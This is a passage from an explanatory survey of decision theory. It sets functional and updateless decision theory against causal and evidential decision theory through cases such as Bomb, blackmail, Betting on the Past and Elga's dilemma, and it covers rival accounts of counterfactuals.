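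The comparison makes taking Left easier to understand, though some of its appeal comes from features MacAskill deliberately removed from his example. A real company that refuses to pay discourages future attackers, but MacAskill's agent is the last person in the universe, so there are none to discourage. Game theory also doesn't clearly favour refusing. Game theorists often require a strategy to be best from every point in the game onwards, including points that the strategy itself makes unlikely. By that standard, the company should pay once it has lost access to its data. Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory in the comments on MacAskill's essay, accepts that the theory drops this requirement.

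### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill draws a general principle from Bomb, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome. An agent who sees the bomb and takes Left violates this principle. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle about near-certainty would work as well.

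The principle is neutral between CDT and EDT, which agree once the agent knows the state of the world, but it favors evaluating individual acts over evaluating policies. Several commenters pointed out that it also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. One describes a variant of counterfactual mugging, with $2 to win and $1 to lose, in which an agent who follows the principle gives up an average gain of 50 cents a toss.

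Demski rejects the principle and judges an agent's choices by the probabilities that define the problem. On this view, anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind a procedure for putting agents into it, and should assess agents by how they fare under that procedure. In Bomb, an agent who would take Left almost always finds Left empty. MacAskill objects that old probabilities can be a bad guide. Someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that she prefers hummus, should choose hummus. Demski replies that "choose whichever I turn out to like" was the best policy from the start, so an updateless agent also chooses hummus.

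Demski compares the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour and lost. Another commenter compares MacAskill's criticism to calling people fools for boarding a plane that crashed. Neither comparison quite fits, because the agent in Bomb knows about the bomb and can still take the other box, whereas the gambler can't withdraw her bet and the passengers didn't know the plane would crash. A closer parallel would be a passenger who learns at the gate that her flight will crash. She should obviously stay behind, and she loses almost nothing by having a policy of avoiding doomed flights. But an agent with a policy of avoiding visible bombs pays $100 nearly every time, because the predictor plants bombs for people with that policy.

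### Blackmail, parenthood and a lost leg

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, gives a plainer case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. An agent has committed an indiscretion that will become public and ruin her unless she makes a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the agent will never be in a similar situation again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this insane because the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

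The tiny demand makes refusing look foolish, but it also makes refusing less likely to be the better policy. If ruin would cost her $1 million, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer threatens fewer than about one in a million people who would refuse.

In Schwarz's Procreation, which involves no predictor, an agent knows that having a child would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, she might well not exist, so an FDT agent has the child. A CDT agent in her position stays childless and has a much better life.

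Suppose that she values a happy life at 100, a miserable life at 40 and never existing at 0. Let *p* be the chance that her father would have stayed childless if FDT had recommended it. Having the child is worth 40, and staying childless is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), so having the child is better if *p* is above 60 per cent. This average gives weight to an outcome in which nobody exists to be badly off. The case also depends on the FDT agent considering what follows wherever her decision procedure runs, even in someone else. An agent who considers only her own policy has no influence over her father's decision. An engineer who wanted to build one successful agent would have no reason to make it reason this way. A reader suggested that FDT agents still do better on average, and Schwarz replied that in Procreation there is no meaningful statistical sense in which they do.

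In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines everyone put into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates a sleeper and predicts, with 99.9 per cent accuracy, whether she would painfully cut off her leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. It wakes her only if it predicts that she would, and waking is very good for her. An FDT agent who has been awake for thirty years cuts off her leg.

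If waking is worth *W* to her and keeping the leg is worth *L*, the policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (*W* − *L*) and the policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × *W*. Cutting is the better policy unless *L* is at least about 99.9 per cent of *W*. This case is harder for FDT's defenders to dismiss than Bomb. An agent whose policy is to take Left in Bomb almost never has to burn, whereas nearly everyone with the policy of cutting has to go through with it, so defenders can't object that the critic has picked a freak event. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of $1,000 and thirty years in place of the drive to the city. Someone who thinks it rational to pay the driver purely because she would otherwise have died in the desert seems committed to cutting off the leg as well.

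### Good dispositions and irrational acts

All three critics accept that a disposition to refuse blackmail or cut off a leg can be worth having. They deny that this makes the act rational when the time comes, just as Weirich denies that the value of being disposed to one-box makes one-boxing rational.

The philosopher Richard Chappell defends the distinction in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* with a story adapted from Derek Parfit. Tom is visibly someone who carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, so Joe does. Joe later takes a pill that makes him visibly someone who ignores threats, and Tom leaves him alone. Then Tom has a mental lapse and threatens him again. Joe ignores the threat, and they both die. Joe was sensible to take the pill, but Chappell thinks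 that ignoring the last threat was disastrously foolish.

Chappell also rejects Yudkowsky's claim that Rachel, Joyce's two-boxer, envies the one-boxer's mere choice. Chappell replies that Rachel would like to have the one-boxer's disposition while the predictor is looking, and then surprise everyone by taking both boxes.

MacAskill compares the distinction to chess. Checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb about developing pieces and guarding the queen. MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. It might then be best to be someone who refuses blackmail, even though each refusal is the wrong act. Schwarz would rather change what agents want. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse blackmail even if she follows CDT, and blackmailers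 will learn to avoid her just as they avoid an FDT agent. But this doesn't help decide what a person without such pride should do.

The opposing view has an older source in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) discusses it and its successors. Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if the agent can expect no other disposition to serve her better, and that acting on a rational disposition is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that "FDT agents simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act."

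Demski argues for closing the gap between acts and dispositions. A CDT agent who could choose her procedure for future problems with predictors would often choose one that behaves like FDT, whereas an FDT agent would choose FDT. It seems awkward for a theory of rational choice if its followers would choose to replace it. But Chappell describes a demon who tortures everyone above some minimum level of rationality, and under that threat the followers of any theory would have reason to become less rational. Defenders of FDT answer that the demon punishes people for how they think, whereas Newcomb's predictor cares only about what they will do. This reply limits Demski's argument to problems where only what people will do matters. Even then, the argument doesn't show that an act must be rational whenever being disposed to perform it would have been useful.

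Gauthier later adopted a compromise, holding in 1993 that an agent should carry out a plan only if she will then be better off than if she had never committed to it. By this test the hitchhiker should pay, since without her commitment she would have died, and the sleeper should cut off her leg, since without hers she would still be asleep. But the agent in Bomb should take Right, because without her commitment to Left she would be alive and only $100 poorer. Schwarz's blackmail victim should pay the dollar for the same reason. Greene objects that the compromise handles threats badly, since a blackmailer who can predict such an agent knows that she will give in.

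### Which theory earns more

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case for FDT on how well its followers do. They argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They say it would be strange to hide textbooks from her in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse. This argument broadens the one-boxer's taunt, "if you're so smart, why aren't you rich?"

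MacAskill answers that the best theory for a daughter depends on the world she lives in. If he could see what was in the boxes and she couldn't, he would want her to follow CDT and take both. Bentham's Bulldog observes that among people who are looking at the bomb, those who follow CDT survive and those who follow FDT die. FDT does better only if we average outcomes from before the prediction, and starting there already means choosing to evaluate policies.

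Greene tries to make the comparison more rigorous by treating decision theory as an experimental science. A drug trial varies the treatment, holds other influences fixed and measures the effect. In Newcomb's problem, the experimenter can vary either the agent's act or the agent's theory. If she varies the act, she has to hold the prediction fixed, and two-boxing earns an extra $1,000. If she varies the theory, the prediction changes with it, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. Both experiments are sound, so the earnings can't determine which one measures rationality. Greene prefers to vary theories, because it would be odd if the more rational of two agents could expect to do worse when both have the same abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck.

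Greene agrees with Yudkowsky that Newcomb's predictor doesn't reward irrationality, because it responds only to the choice it expects. A demon who killed everyone who followed CDT would be different. We would learn as little about CDT from its followers' deaths as we would about a drug from a trial in which someone poisoned all the patients taking it.

Greene's method gives FDT less support in Bomb than one might expect. Greene begins the experiment when the agent could first adopt a theory, because the theory can have no effects before then. If the prediction came before her birth, the experiment would test whatever produced her, not her decision-making. MacAskill's predictor is long dead. If it ran its simulation before she could adopt any theory, her theory never affected the bomb, and by Greene's causal standard she should pay the $100. An FDT agent would still take Left, because the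 date of the simulation makes no difference to her.

Wells thinks we can judge people's rationality by comparing their earnings only if they had the same opportunities. In his Bluecomb, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing for anyone else. Blue-eyed people who take one box end up much richer than green-eyed people who take two, but would have been richer still had they taken both. Wells argues that opportunities are also unequal in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor might scan for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and fill the opaque box for people who have it.

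Wells makes the same point about agents who behave as policy reasoning recommends. In Viewcomb, an agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing or pay a fee not to look. If the predictor is 90 per cent reliable, an EDT agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look. An agent who looks and still takes one box is richer on average than the EDT agent, but Wells calls her theory insane and attributes her wealth to the opportunities the predictor gives her.

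Wells's test also undermines the average that favours Left in Bomb. If everyone faces a bomb, those who take Right do better, and if everyone faces an empty box, they all take it and do equally well. The agents who would take Left do better on average only because they face fewer bombs. A defender of policies will answer that this is hardly luck, since an agent who reasoned differently about bombs would have got a different forecast from an accurate predictor, while nobody can become blue-eyed by reasoning differently. Wells equalises everything that the present act can't cause, which again assumes that acts are the right thing to evaluate.

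Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which outcomes depend only on the agent's behaviour. Schwarz objects that a CDT agent won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, since the outcome also depends on a box whose contents she can't influence. Bentham's Bulldog describes a different predictor, who gives $1,000,000 to people who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so CDT agents do better there.

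*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that for every predictor who rewards would-be two-boxers in this way, there could be another who rewards would-be one-boxers, so the gains cancel. Each predictor also offers $1,000, so an FDT agent gets $1,000 from the first and $1,001,000 from the second, while a CDT agent gets the reverse. After these pairs cancel, FDT still has its advantage in the original Newcomb's problem.

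The argument requires equal weights for the two predictors, and nobody has shown that equal weights are right. It is more persuasive against an attempt to cancel Newcomb's problem itself by reversing the predictor's rule. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only for agents it expects to take both boxes *in the problem they are facing*. An FDT agent then takes both and gets $1,001,000, the same as a CDT agent, so reversing the rule doesn't make her lose. She responds to whatever rule the predictor uses, which gives her an advantage when outcomes are averaged from a point before the prediction. A commenter objects that each theory is still best by its own definition of expected utility, and that CDT and FDT may answer different questions, one about acts and the other about algorithms.

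### Whether the agent might be the simulation

Some defenders of taking Left argue, as in counterfactual mugging, that the agent may be the predictor's simulation. If the simulated agent read the same note, choosing Left could cause the predictor to leave the real box empty, which would save the real agent $100. Guaranteed Payoffs wouldn't apply, because an agent who might be the simulation doesn't know what her act leads to.

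The agent's chance of being a simulation depends on her own policy, although one commenter thinks she is almost certainly simulated. Suppose she considers herself equally likely to be any agent who reads the note, and cares about the real agent's welfare whether or not she is that agent. If her policy is to take Right, a simulated agent and a real one both read the note nearly every time, so her chance of being real is about one-half. A CDT agent with these odds takes Right if her life is worth more than $200. If her policy is to take Left, the real agent reads the note only once in a trillion trillion cases, so she is almost certainly simulated. If the simulated agent chose Right, the predictor would plant a bomb, and the real agent would follow her policy of taking Left and die. A CDT agent therefore takes Left however highly she values her life. Either choice is stable under CDT once she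 expects to make it. The simulation argument can make taking Left acceptable, but it doesn't show that an agent who expects to take Right is making a mistake.

Bentham's Bulldog objects first that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case a conscious agent knows that she is real. The second objection is that a self-interested simulated agent would care about herself, not about a real person's $100. A commenter on MacAskill's essay develops this second point. If the simulation ends as soon as she chooses, her choice affects her only if she is real, so a selfish agent takes Right. Updateless decision theory can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because its agents value whole histories of the world regardless of which person in them they are. Another commenter replied that even a selfish agent would have wanted to commit to Left before opening her eyes. That may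 be so, but she made no such commitment, and the two commenters agreed that taking Right would then be rational.

The argument is also less convincing if the predictor uses some method other than simulation. One could insist that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious, but then the choice of a box would depend on a substantial claim about minds.

Another version doesn't involve simulations. According to a comment that a reader quoted to Schwarz, the person facing the blackmailer may be merely hypothetical, and whether she is real depends on whether she pays. Schwarz answers that he is certain he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He thinks the commenter probably means that an agent who refuses is in a very improbable situation, but he finds no argument for why this should affect a rational choice.

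### A theory of commitment

Another proposal from July 2026 is meant to settle the dispute by dropping the claim that taking Left is rational. It separates decision theory, which is about rational choices, from a theory of commitment, which is about the choices an agent would do well to bind herself to in advance. She can make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She then pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes Left, as an FDT agent would. She may think it irrational to burn to death and still do it out of loyalty to her earlier self.

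This requires the agent to have actually made a commitment early enough. Greene finds the same limitation in Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice, under which an agent sticks to plans she has resolved to follow. If she first hears of the predictor when she has to choose, she has had no chance to resolve anything. Christopher Meacham's 2010 theory relies instead on what she would have bound herself to do, but this bases her reason to burn on a commitment she never made. A general commitment made in youth would cover predictors she had never heard of, but a CDT agent would still make an exception for one that died before she was born.

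People also probably can't bind themselves in this way. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow must still decide tomorrow whether to do it, and can treat the resolution as advice from her past self. If the commitment in Bomb is only advice, the agent can ignore it and pay the $100, so she still needs a reason to follow it. If the commitment instead leaves her unable to take Right, she has no choice for a theory of rational acts to assess.

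## Counterfactuals as nearest possible worlds

The case for taking Left in Bomb rests on a claim about the past: if the agent had been disposed to take Left, the predictor would have put no bomb in it. Philosophers usually explain such claims with a theory that Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and David Lewis developed in 1973. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the worlds most like ours in which A happens. For example, a dry match would have lit if someone had struck it, because it lights in the most similar worlds where someone strikes it. Worlds where the match is wet are less similar, so they don't count.

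We can evaluate few counterfactuals with the theory until we specify what makes worlds similar. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out Lewis's 1979 answer, on which the most similar worlds share our history until just before A. If our world is deterministic, a small violation of its laws, which Lewis called a miracle, then brings A about, and afterwards events follow our laws again. For example, if a commuter had caught a different train this morning, a few neurons would have fired differently shortly before she chose, but yesterday would have been the same.

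Allan Gibbard and William Harper put these conditionals into a formula for expected value. The value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(if she did A, O would result) × V(O)

where the sum runs over the outcomes *O*, and V(*O*) is the value of each. In Newcomb's problem, the nearest worlds where the agent changes her choice share our history until a moment before she chooses, so they share the forecast. If the opaque box is full, it would be full whichever choice she made. That is why a CDT agent uses the same probability of a full box for both acts.

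### A formula with three ingredients

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* splits the calculation into three parts:

U(A) = C · would_A · D

*C* lists the agent's credences, or degrees of belief, in the possible worlds, and *D* lists how desirable each world is. The middle term is an imaging function. For each world, it gives the probabilities of the worlds that would result if the agent did A there. She works out how good the result of A would be in each world, then averages these values, weighted by her credences.

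Gallow's example has two boxes, Lefty and Righty. A predictor put $100 in each box if it expected the agent to take Lefty, and $10 in each if it expected her to take Righty. The agent is certain that the prediction is right. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that she will take Lefty.

| World | Credence | If she took Lefty | If she took Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in each box, takes Lefty | 0.7 | $100 | $100 |
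| $100 in each box, takes Righty | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| $10 in each box, takes Lefty | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 in each box, takes Righty | 0.3 | $10 | $10 |

A CDT agent values either box at 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $10 = $73, so she is indifferent between them. An EDT agent values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, and would pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. Gallow points out that a friend who could see into the boxes would think the EDT agent was wasting her money, because both boxes hold the same amount.

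A different imaging function would change the result. Suppose that taking Lefty always leads to the world where the predictor foresaw Lefty, and likewise for Righty. The third column is then $100 in every row, and the fourth is $10. With the same credences and desires, Lefty is $90 better. An agent who reasons about policies can therefore accept the formula and disagree with the CDT agent only about what "would" means.

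### Whether the prediction stays fixed

A backtracking counterfactual is a claim that if the present had been different, some earlier event would have been different too. People make such claims in conversation: "If the parcel had come today, he would have posted it on Monday." Lewis allowed that special contexts call for this reading but excluded it from his standard account. A world with a different forecast has to differ from ours since yesterday, while a world where only the agent's brain changes, just before she chooses, matches ours until that moment and is therefore more similar to it. Causal decision theorists also have a practical reason to exclude backtracking. The agent can't influence the forecast, so an evaluation that lets it vary with her choice credits the choice with something it doesn't cause.

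Defenders of backtracking reply that we shouldn't imagine a last-moment change in the agent's brain, because the psychology that the predictor studied also produces her choice. If she had chosen differently, she would probably have been a different sort of person, and the predictor would have noticed. In 1981, Terence Horgan defended a backtracking reading of Newcomb's problem, in which the worlds that matter most are those where the predictor is still right.

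In the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny's "non-Nashian" game theory, the prediction depends on the decision by assumption. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. This test holds the other players' choices fixed, as CDT holds the forecast fixed. In the non-Nashian theory, if a player had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen it and responded. If the predictor is one of the players, the agent compares only the outcomes in which the prediction is right, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and takes one box.

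The argument from psychology also applies to the smoking lesion problem, where a policy reasoner doesn't want it. The lesion helps to produce the agent's choice, so if she had abstained, she probably wouldn't have loved smoking, and so probably wouldn't have had the lesion. By this reasoning she should abstain, but under FDT she should smoke. A policy reasoner therefore needs counterfactuals in which the prediction varies with the choice but the lesion doesn't. Neither Lewis's account, which holds both fixed, nor backtracking through a shared cause, which lets both vary, provides them.

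### Betting on the Past

Arif Ahmed's Betting on the Past has the structure of Newcomb's problem but no predictor. An agent must take one of two bets on a proposition P.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that the world's past causes the agent to take Bet 2. *Causal Decision Theory is false* adds an assumption called soft determinism, which the agent believes. Under this assumption, she is free to take either bet, but at every past time there was already a determining cause of whichever bet she takes.

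If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she gains $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. The other two cells of the table are impossible, so taking Bet 2 guarantees her $1. Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

A CDT agent takes Bet 1. P is about the past, so she gives it a single probability *p* and holds it fixed:

- Bet 1: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1
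- Bet 2: *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever *p* is. If *p* is 90 per cent, she values Bet 1 at $8.90, although she knows that nobody who takes it ever wins. Her calculation gives weight to a world where the past determined that she would take Bet 2, but a miracle lets her take Bet 1.

Schwarz, however, leans towards Bet 1 in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* and doesn't regard the case as a serious challenge to CDT. A two-boxer has some reason to agree, because the dominance argument is the same in both problems. But a two-boxer can usually say that the predictor might have erred and made the larger prize available, whereas here it was never available to anyone who would take Bet 1.

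A policy reasoner takes Bet 2. She thinks that if she had been disposed to take Bet 1, the past would have been different. This backtracking counterfactual follows from determinism as long as the laws stay the same, so she doesn't have to guess what a predictor would have noticed about her.

### Changing the past or changing the laws

In a deterministic world, the laws and the state of the world at any earlier time together entail everything an agent does, so imagining her acting differently means changing the past or the laws. Schwarz describes the resulting difficulty for CDT in *Decision-making under determinism*. The agent controls neither the distant past nor the laws, so CDT seems to require her to hold both fixed, but together they settle what she will do. McNamara observes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that this easily yields counterexamples to CDT.

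Lewis's miracles change the laws, whereas Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. On their view, if the agent had acted differently, the world would have been slightly different throughout its history. P would therefore have been false if she had taken Bet 1, so a CDT agent takes Bet 2. The view gives much less help to one-boxers, because the differences in the past can be microscopic, and a microscopic difference need not change a predictor's forecast.

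Each choice leads to trouble with a different bet. In Ahmed's Betting on the Laws, a scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She must affirm L or deny it, and cares only about being right. She should obviously affirm it. But if miracles are allowed, CDT never ranks affirming above denying. There are two ways in which it could be true that she would be right to affirm L:

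- She does affirm L, and L is true. L and the past then guarantee that she affirms it. If she had denied it, a miracle would have broken L, and her denial would have been correct.
- She denies L, but if she had affirmed it, L would have been true. The world where she affirms it shares our past, so L and that past lead to her affirming it. She didn't affirm it, so L must be false in our world, and her denial is correct.

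Denying L would therefore succeed whenever affirming it would, so denying it is at least as likely to succeed, even if she is 99 per cent sure of L.

Schwarz thinks this is the real challenge to CDT. Goodman and Dorr avoid it because, on their view, the laws stay the same whatever the scientist does. But Williamson and Sandgren describe a similar problem for them in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021). A scientist convinced of determinism must affirm or deny that the universe was once in a particular state, and her evidence strongly favours affirming it. If the past varies with her choice, the argument about L applies to that state too, and CDT permits her to deny it.

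### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) puts the two kinds of bet together to show that a new account of "would" can't remove the conflict. Suppose an agent can raise her hand or not, and let D be a deterministic theory that she thinks is more likely true than false. Let H be the proposition that D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that she raises her hand. Elga gives her the same beliefs in two problems.

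- **Betting on the laws.** Raising her hand affirms D and not raising it denies D. She cares only about being right.
- **Newcomb on the past.** She receives a large prize *M* if H is true. She also receives a small bonus *T* if she doesn't raise her hand.

It seems she should raise her hand in the first problem. In the second, the two-boxer's argument implies that she shouldn't, since she can't influence H and the bonus is extra money either way. Elga proves that these answers are incompatible under any theory that values an act by averaging its outcomes on the supposition that she performs it. EDT and the main versions of CDT all work like this and differ only in how they make the supposition.

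The proof is short. Write P_R for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P_N for those on the supposition that she doesn't. The two answers then require

P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H) ≤ P_N(H) ≤ P_N(not D) < P_R(D)

1. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true, so H is at least as probable as D.
2. She should keep her hand down in the second problem however large *M* is and however small *T* is. Supposing that she raises it therefore can't make H more probable.
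3. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false.
4. She should affirm D in the first problem, so raising her hand must be more likely to be right than keeping it down.

The chain of inequalities implies that P_R(D) is less than itself, a contradiction. An EDT agent and a CDT agent who lets the past vary both avoid it by rejecting the two-boxer's answer. A CDT agent who allows miracles instead rejects the obvious answer about the laws.

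Elga also shows why she can't hold everything beyond her influence fixed. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident of D and keeps that confidence whichever act she supposes. H must then be at least 90 per cent likely if she supposes that she raises her hand and at most 10 per cent likely if she supposes that she doesn't, so its probability can't stay fixed. The probabilities of D and H could both stay fixed only if she thought D no more than 50 per cent likely.

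*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) defends CDT by treating the laws as a predictor. An agent who is confident of D should also be confident that D predicts whatever she does. As she leans towards an act, her beliefs about the prediction change, and CDT's advice can change with them. Elga's proof starts both problems from the same probabilities. Fusco argues that an agent who updates her probabilities as she deliberates doesn't have to evaluate her acts from that shared starting point. The argument uses the method Joyce and Arntzenius apply to the choice between Aleppo and Damascus. It could explain how the agent reaches different acts in the two problems. But Elga's result about holding D and H fixed involves only one set of probabilities, so dropping the shared starting point doesn't remove that result.

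### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Another way to repair CDT is to give no weight to outcomes that can't happen. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose "Selective" CDT. The agent discards every combination of an act and a state that she is certain would break the laws of nature, rescales the probabilities of the remaining states for each act, and then applies CDT as usual. In Betting on the Past, this removes the $10 gain and the $10 loss, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

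In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent isn't certain that any particular outcome would break a law, so she discards none and takes both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the theory leads to two-boxing in every version. It is also unclear how sure she must be to discard an outcome. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether she should discard the $10 gain if she is only 99 per cent confident that the past and the laws rule it out.

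Joyce responds that Betting on the Past isn't a real choice. If the states already determine what the agent does, she can find out which bet she takes, but she couldn't have done better. Kment objects with a bet on determinism. The first option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and gains $1 if it is false. If only worlds with a real choice count, the agent should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and take the second option, even when she is nearly certain that she will lose $1,000,000.

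Selective CDT doesn't handle Betting on the Laws, so Williamson and Sandgren offer two further repairs. The first adds impossible worlds, where the laws and the past are the same as ours but the agent does something they rule out. The nearest of these worlds are the ones with the fewest other impossibilities. The scientist would then be right to affirm L exactly when L is true. The second repair interprets her statement as being about the laws of the actual world, which stay the same whatever she does in another world. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also answers Ahmed with an account that keeps both the past and the laws. All of these except the reinterpretation of the scientist's statement depend on making sense of an agent doing what the facts make impossible. The same difficulty arises when the agent is a fixed program.

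Kment prefers a single repair for both of Ahmed's cases. The agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. Bet 1 is compatible with them only if P is false, so it is worth −$1. Bet 2 is compatible with them only if P is true, so it is worth $1.

Kment tests Selective CDT with a variant of this case that adds a coin tossed yesterday, which had a 40 per cent chance of landing heads. P is again the proposition that the past and the laws guarantee that the agent takes the second bet. The first bet pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and the second pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she takes the first bet, P is false, so she wins only on heads, 40 per cent of the time. If she takes the second, she wins on tails, 60 per cent of the time. But either bet could win or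 lose without breaking a law, so according to Kment a follower of Selective CDT has nothing to discard. She holds the probability of P fixed at *p*, values the first bet at 0.4 + 0.6*p* and the second at 0.6*p*, and therefore takes the first, even though it is less likely to win.

Kment's theory gives the same values as EDT when the agent is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and the same values as CDT when she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is 99 per cent reliable and she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that such facts determine her choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If she is certain that they don't, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

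The values stay the same whether the past and the laws make one choice 99 or 99.99 per cent likely, and jump only when she becomes certain that they guarantee it. Kment replies that this jump is less surprising once one sees that her beliefs about the box, given that an act is compatible with the past and the laws, jump at the same point.

Kment's theory also supports two-boxing less than it seems to. Suppose that the figures above apply whether or not determinism is true, and that she considers herself equally likely to take one box or two if something determines her choice. One-boxing is then better if she gives determinism a probability above about 0.2 per cent. Few people could be that sure determinism is false, so in practice one-boxing would usually be the better choice under Kment's theory.

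### After an oracle has spoken

An oracle with foreknowledge makes it even harder to decide what to hold fixed. The oracle's announcement comes before the agent's choice, but later events cause it, including events her choice affects. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that such cases raise no new problem for CDT, as long as the imaging function treats them correctly.

In one example, Santa has given a toy to one of two sisters and coal to the other. The older sister may put a sticker on either gift. An oracle tells her that the gift she puts it on contains the toy. If she holds the announcement and its truth fixed, putting the sticker on her own gift seems to get her the toy. Under Christopher Hitchcock's decision theory, she should reason this way. Gallow says the sticker makes no difference, since Santa has already distributed the gifts.

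Gallow's constraint requires her to suppose that her choice is independent of the announcement. She imagines a choice that isn't influenced by anything in its causal past, including the announcement, and works out what else would have to change. If her gift contains the toy and she puts the sticker on her sister's, the sticker is on the coal. She can't suppose that the toy would move to keep the announcement true. A policy reasoner agrees that the sticker is worthless. A girl who always puts it on her own gift hears this announcement only when she has the toy, but her policy doesn't make her more likely to have it.

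Gallow also requires that facts the choice doesn't affect stay the same when an agent imagines choosing differently. Suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed, and an agent can take a bet that gains $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. The oracle tells her that the coin will land tails. If the imaging function uses only the coin's chances, betting would be worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25 in every world, so a CDT agent would bet despite the warning. Under Gallow's requirement, the coin still lands tails when she imagines betting, because her bet has no influence on it. She would then be certain to lose $50, so she declines and gets $0. People reason this way about past bets too. Someone who declined to bet on heads and then saw heads come up will say that she would have won.

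The result is less tidy when her choice does affect what the oracle foresaw. In another of Gallow's cases, she must toss either a black coin, which lands heads two-thirds of the time, or a white one, which lands tails two-thirds of the time. The black coin wins her $90 on heads and loses her $90 on tails. The white coin pays nothing. The oracle tells her that the coin she tosses will land tails.

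If she tosses the black coin, the announcement was about that coin, and she loses $90. If she tosses the white coin, the announcement was about the white coin and was no evidence of how the black one would have landed. Tossing the black one would then have been worth ⅔ × $90 − ⅓ × $90 = $30. If the probability that she will toss the black coin is *b*, the value of tossing it is 30 − 120*b* dollars. She prefers the white coin when *b* is above 25 per cent and the black one when it is below. Gallow thinks that this instability is a defect in CDT, but that the oracle doesn't create it, since it also occurs in Death in Damascus.

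Gallow calls it a fatalistic illusion to think that the agent should take the sure $0 because her coin will land tails whatever she does. She knows that the coin she tosses will land tails, but she doesn't know that the other coin would have landed tails if she had tossed it. Anyone who hears "tails" and tosses the black coin does lose, but this favours the sure payment only if the agent may hold the announcement fixed while she changes coins, which Gallow's constraint forbids.

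A similar mistake could get a soldier killed. She can spend her savings on armour that raises her chance of surviving a battle from 10 to 90 per cent. The oracle tells her that she will survive, so she may conclude that the armour is a waste of money. If she values her life at ten times her savings, CDT recommends whichever choice she confidently expects to make. It recommends against the armour if she thinks she is less than 20 per cent likely to buy it. Above 20 per cent, it recommends buying the armour, because if she does buy it, the armour is probably what saves her.

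Sometimes the agent should stop believing the announcement. If she can have $1 or $100 and the oracle has said that she will take the $1, Gallow advises taking the $100. As she carries out her decision, she should become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that she misheard it. Had she taken the $100, the oracle would either have said something else or spoken falsely. She doesn't need to know which, but a policy reasoner does, because what the oracle would have said determines how much each policy earns. Gallow's constraint doesn't supply this. Under it, the agent imagines a choice that the announcement didn't influence, whereas a policy is a rule for responding to announcements.

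## Counterfactuals as changes to an algorithm's output

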